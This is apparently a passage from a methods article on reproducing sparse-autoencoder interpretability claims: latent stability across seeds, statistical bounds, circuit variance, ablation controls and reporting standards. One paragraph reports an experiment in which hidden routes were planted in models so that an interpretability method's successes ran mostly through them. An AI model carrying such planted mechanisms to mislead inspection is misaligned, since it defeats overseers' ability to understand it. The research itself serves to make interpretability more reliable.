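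| The dictionary is complete, or a feature is absent | Only completeness for a stated task makes sense | Further runs find no new latents | Further runs cover no new region |

Which column applies should depend on how the claim is worded. A researcher has to show that a particular latent reappears in other training runs if they claim it is a unit of the model, but not if they claim only that the model distinguishes two kinds of text.

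### A latent in a released SAE

To check a claim about a latent in a released SAE, a second researcher downloads the weights, collects activations from the same layer of the same model and looks at where the latent fires. This doesn't require the original seed, but it does require some details that are easy to leave out: the version of the model, the exact point in the layer where the activations were taken, any rescaling of them and, for a BatchTopK SAE, the fixed threshold. A mistake in any of these can change most of the activations and look like a failed reproduction.

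The latent should fire on the same tokens with similar strength, though small numerical differences between GPUs don't matter here. Its explanation should get a similar detection score on new text. The passages used to generate the explanation can't test it, because the language model wrote it to fit them. The claim fails if the latent often fires on unrelated text or misses many court citations.

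### A concept that the model represents

The claim that Pythia represents country names in case citations is about the model, so it can be reproduced without an SAE. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. If a probe can identify these names in new court documents, and does clearly better than probes trained on shuffled labels or on a randomly initialised Pythia, the information is in the activations whether or not another SAE has a latent for it.

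The word "represents" can also mean that the system uses the information, not just that an observer can decode it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction one of their proposed principles for moving from observations of a network to claims about its mechanisms, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Their example is human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. For a language model, the stronger claim requires an intervention that changes the information and alters the model's behaviour as predicted.

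A missing match in a second SAE therefore doesn't refute a claim about a concept. The claim fails if probes do no better than their controls and no single latent or small group of latents in other runs identifies the concept. A claim in the stronger sense also fails if careful interventions have no effect.

A researcher may claim that the model represents a concept as one particular direction, which is the latent's direction. The latent is then what Ghosh and colleagues call a scientific object, and they recommend explicitly checking whether such latents are reproducible, which means training more SAEs.

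### How many runs show that a latent returns

Suppose a latent has a match in every one of $n$ further runs. If its true reappearance probability is $p$, the chance of this is $p^n$. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Matches | Lower bound on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
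| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 of 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Most new runs could still miss a latent that was matched in three runs out of three. Showing that a new run has at least a 0.95 probability of containing a match takes 59 matches out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if one run misses. Even with the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, a latent that just reaches their cut-off for stability, with matches in 91 of 95 runs, has a lower bound of about 0.91 on this probability.

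A few runs are more useful for ruling out stability than for establishing it. One miss in three runs would be surprising for a latent with a 0.99 probability of matching in each run, and a latent with a probability of 0.05 has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching all three times. But three misses in three runs don't show that a latent is very unstable, since they are compatible at the 95% confidence level with any probability up to 0.63.

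These bounds can be too pessimistic because they assume that nothing else is known about the latent. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about half of the latents were stable. If a randomly chosen latent from that SAE matched in three runs out of three, it would have a roughly 75 to 85 percent chance of being stable, depending on how often the less stable latents reappear. This estimate doesn't apply to a latent that a researcher picked because it was rare or striking, or to a model whose share of stable latents hasn't been measured. The same caution applies to predicting stability from a single run.

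The bounds also cover only the sources of randomness that varied between the runs. Fifty-nine matches between SAEs that saw the same data in the same order show that the latent reappears when the starting weights change, but not whether it reappears when the data order changes.

Song and colleagues find two or three runs sufficient because they estimate an average over the whole dictionary. With 16,384 latents, PW-MCC can be quite precise after one comparison, even though how likely each latent is to reappear remains almost unknown. Two or three runs are therefore a reasonable standard for choosing between SAE designs, but weak evidence for a claim about a particular latent.

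### A circuit through named latents

A diagram of a circuit through five latents is a claim about all five and about the connections between them.

The average reappearance probability on GPT-2 was about 0.75. If each of the five latents had that probability and they returned independently, all five would return in $0.75^5$, or about 24 percent, of new runs. Independence is doubtful when the latents belong to the same SAE, because one run produces all of them. If a new run divides a region of activation space differently, several neighbouring latents may disappear together, so all five would be more likely to return when one does. Learning one latent can also make a run less likely to learn another. Without knowing how the latents are related, the chance that all five return could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent. Independence is more plausible for latents from different layers if each layer's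 SAE has its own seed.

The average of 0.75 also combines very different latents. About 10 percent of them were unstable, so five latents drawn at random would include at least one unstable latent about 41 percent of the time. A circuit with an unstable latent will almost never reappear in full. Five latents that each have a 0.95 probability of reappearing would all reappear in 77 percent of runs, if they did so independently. Researchers should therefore count how often the whole circuit reappears instead of calculating it from an average.

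Circuits can vary even when no SAE is involved. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and the same algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces of the network. More than one explanation can therefore pass the usual tests, even when the search is exhaustive.

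Larger models add statistical noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit discovery on resampled sets of prompts, using methods that score each connection by its estimated effect on the output. Under bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their connections. The average circuit error was 0.440, the highest of the resampling schemes tested, so these circuits were also less faithful to the model than those from the other schemes. The components stayed fixed in this experiment. A circuit of SAE latents can vary for the same reasons, and also because the latents change with the seed.

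Not all of this variation counts against a circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds:

- Resampling variance appears when new prompts come from the same distribution. Their new discovery method, CEAP, reduces it substantially, so much of it seems to come from imprecise estimates.
- Rephrasing variance appears when the wording changes. They attribute it to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different prompt templates.
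- Sample-wise variance appears when a circuit that works well on average has extremely poor scores on some prompts. They consider it largely benign, because the scores often result from how researchers define unfaithfulness.

If a circuit disappears on new prompts from the same template, it has failed to reproduce. If it disappears only when the template changes, the original claim was probably too broad, and the researcher should limit it to the templates they tested.

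Evidence also conflicts on whether different circuits for one task are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different structures but the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Both results may be right, since changing the prompts and changing the method of analysis are different tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. In language models from three families, alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

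None of this shows how circuits of latents behave, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists as an open question. Until someone tests it, a claim about named latents requires those latents to reappear in other runs with similar effects on one another. If the researcher claims only that the model follows certain steps, such as identifying the court before interpreting the abbreviation, a circuit of different latents that carries out the same steps is enough. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for whatever stays the same when the implementation changes, and cite studies in which the algorithm persisted although the components did not. The claim about steps fails if circuits from different runs compute different intermediate quantities, or if replacing one circuit with the other changes the model's answers.

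### Steering and ablation

A claim that adding a particular vector changes a model's output in a particular way is easy to check if the researcher publishes the vector. The effect should be similar in size on new prompts and larger than the effect of control vectors, and unrelated behaviour should stay mostly the same. The claim doesn't require another SAE to contain a matching latent. But if the researcher attributes the effect to a feature of the model that other SAEs should also find, then matching latents from other runs should have the same effect.

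For ablation, Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a set of components is for a behaviour as

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance after ablation}}{\text{average performance before ablation}}$$

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example with attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. In a small model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, removing four heads lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, a necessity of 0.82. Removing four other heads from the same layer gave an accuracy of 0.847, a necessity of about zero. This comparison is essential because the drop alone might only show that removing any four heads from that layer lowers accuracy.

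Random controls like these also depend on a seed, and using only one can be badly misleading. Xu also studied induction, the ability to recognise a repeated token and predict what followed it earlier, in Pythia 1B. The unmodified model was right 4.05 percent of the time on a synthetic test, and removing the heads Xu had identified reduced this to zero. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random with one seed, from the same layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05 percent.

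Reported alone, the control's result of 36.05 percent would look like a discovery about heads that suppress induction. Xu repeated the control with eight other seeds and got an average of 8.02 percent, with a range from 0.65 to 28.30 percent. The standard error of that average is about 2.9 percentage points, so it is unclear whether removing random heads raises accuracy at all. Xu tried several further controls and could not find a consistent mechanism behind the original result.

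A different seed could have misled readers in the opposite direction. If Xu had used only the seed that gave 0.65 percent, removing random heads would have looked almost as damaging as removing the circuit. In another model, OLMo 1B, all eight draws were between 0.75 and 1.95 percent, against 1.00 percent for the unmodified model, so one seed would have been enough. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Using five every time would be safer, because a misleading draw can look ordinary. Repeating an ablation takes far less compute than training an SAE. The same advice applies to controls that remove random latents.

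The effect can also depend on what replaces the ablated activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than resampling their activations did. A reproduction that uses a different replacement therefore tests a different claim.

A small effect from ablating a latent is also ambiguous, because the latent may be unimportant or the rest of the model may have made up for its absence. In Xu's code-word model, removing any one of the four heads left accuracy at 0.596 or higher, because the heads were partly redundant. Hu and colleagues point out that other components can also compensate for an ablation. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers temporarily silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it.

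Even a perfect reproduction of an effect doesn't confirm its explanation. The hidden routes that Liu and Chen planted in models were a particular problem for distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to control the output. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes worked mainly through the planted routes when those routes produced unusual activity in single neurons. A second laboratory using the same model and method would get the same successes, still mostly through the wrong routes.

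The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. At most 0.8 percent of successful interventions on GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on unusual activity in single neurons, though Liu and Chen's test can miss unusual combinations of normal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent in one setting that excluded the directions the model would normally use. SAE training doesn't optimise latents to control a particular output, so steering with one may be less likely to work through unusual activity. The risk increases if a researcher tries thousands of latents and reports the one with the strongest effect.

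### A complete dictionary or an absent feature

Claims of absence need the most evidence. If an SAE finds a feature with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a feature has a 0.5 probability of appearing in any given run, the chance that it appears in none of five runs is only 3 percent. If the probability is 0.05, that chance is 77 percent for five runs and 60 percent for ten. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 59 runs, or 299 if the probability is 0.01.

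A claim that the dictionary is complete covers all features at once, so it needs even more runs. Suppose a model has 1,000 features that each appear in 5 percent of runs. After 59 runs, about 48 would still be missing on average. It would take 135 runs to bring that average below one.

Running more seeds won't reveal every feature, because an SAE may have no chance of learning some of them. The training text might contain no examples of them, or the SAE's objective might always favour other latents. Researchers who want to claim that a feature is absent should therefore vary the text, the dictionary size and the SAE type as well as the seed. If they know what they are looking for, they should also label examples and train a probe. Finding the feature with any of these methods refutes the claim. If every method fails, researchers can say how common or detectable the feature would have to be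 for the search to have found it, but they can't conclude that the model lacks it.

Completeness for a particular behaviour is easier to test. Barez and colleagues propose measuring coverage, the share of relevant prompts on which the identified components have more than some minimum effect. If the latents linked to refusals affect only 60 percent of refused requests, the account is incomplete, and researchers can examine the other 40 percent for what is missing. High coverage applies only to the prompts tested, so it can't show that a model never lies.

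### What the proposed standards cost

Existing proposals differ on when researchers should check reproducibility. Song and colleagues let researchers omit PW-MCC from one-off applied studies if they report the omission as a limitation. But the conclusions of such studies often depend on a few named latents, so a match count for each of those latents would be more useful than PW-MCC. Ghosh and colleagues' rule fits these studies better because it applies whenever the latents themselves are under study, but it doesn't specify a number of runs.

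Barez and colleagues go further, asking SAE studies to report stability across seeds, test latents by intervention, compare several SAE types, and present the latents as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true features. They acknowledge that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies and that its thresholds may be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues give no thresholds and intend their principles as questions to revisit during a project. These principles help establish what kind of claim a result supports, and the formulas above then give the number of runs.

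The compute needed for those runs depends on the dictionary. Song and colleagues report under two GPU-days per run, so three further runs would take under six GPU-days and 59 would take under 118. For a cross-layer transcoder, a related dictionary that covers all of a model's layers, Barez and colleagues give a figure of about 3,844 H100 GPU-hours for Gemma-2-9B. Three further runs would take about 11,500 GPU-hours. Fifty-nine would take about 227,000, or 26 years on a single GPU, which is more compute than most research groups can get.

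Releasing materials takes far fewer resources. An SAE with 16,384 latents for a model with 768 dimensions has about 25 million weights, or 100 megabytes in single precision. With the weights, anyone can check claims about that SAE's latents and repeat steering experiments with them. Seeds, data order and software versions let others attempt an exact rerun or change one source of randomness at a time.

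But documentation cannot show that a latent would reappear with another seed. Retraining is the only direct test, and one set of runs can serve many studies because each run tests every latent in the dictionary. Sixty SAEs of the size above would take up about six gigabytes. If the developers of widely used SAEs released several seeds together, applied researchers could look up matches for their latents without training anything. For dictionaries that are too expensive to retrain, limiting claims to the released weights, or supporting them with probes and interventions, is more sensible than presenting one extra run as proof of stability.

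### A reporting checklist

- State whether the claim is about a latent in one file, a concept in the model, a circuit or the effect of an intervention. This prevents a description of one SAE from turning into a claim about the model.
- Release the weights with the model version, the layer position and any rescaling of the activations. Otherwise a difference in preprocessing can pass for a failed reproduction.
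- Record a seed for each kind of random draw, along with the data order, software versions and GPU type. Without this record, SAEs that share a starting point can pass for independent runs.
- Report matches for each named latent as a count, such as 3 of 3, with the matching rule and what varied between runs. The word "stable" alone can hide a lower bound of 0.37.
- For a circuit, report how often the whole set of latents returned, and list the prompt templates and analysis settings. A high average for single latents can hide a circuit that rarely returns whole.
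- Repeat random controls with at least five seeds, give the range and specify what replaced the ablated activations. This prevents one unusual draw, like the 36.05 percent, from deciding the conclusion.
- For a claim of absence, give the lowest reappearance probability that the runs could have detected, and the result of a probe if one is possible. This prevents a feature that the SAEs missed from passing for one that the model lacks.
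- List the checks that were too expensive to run, so that readers don't mistake an untested assumption for a result.
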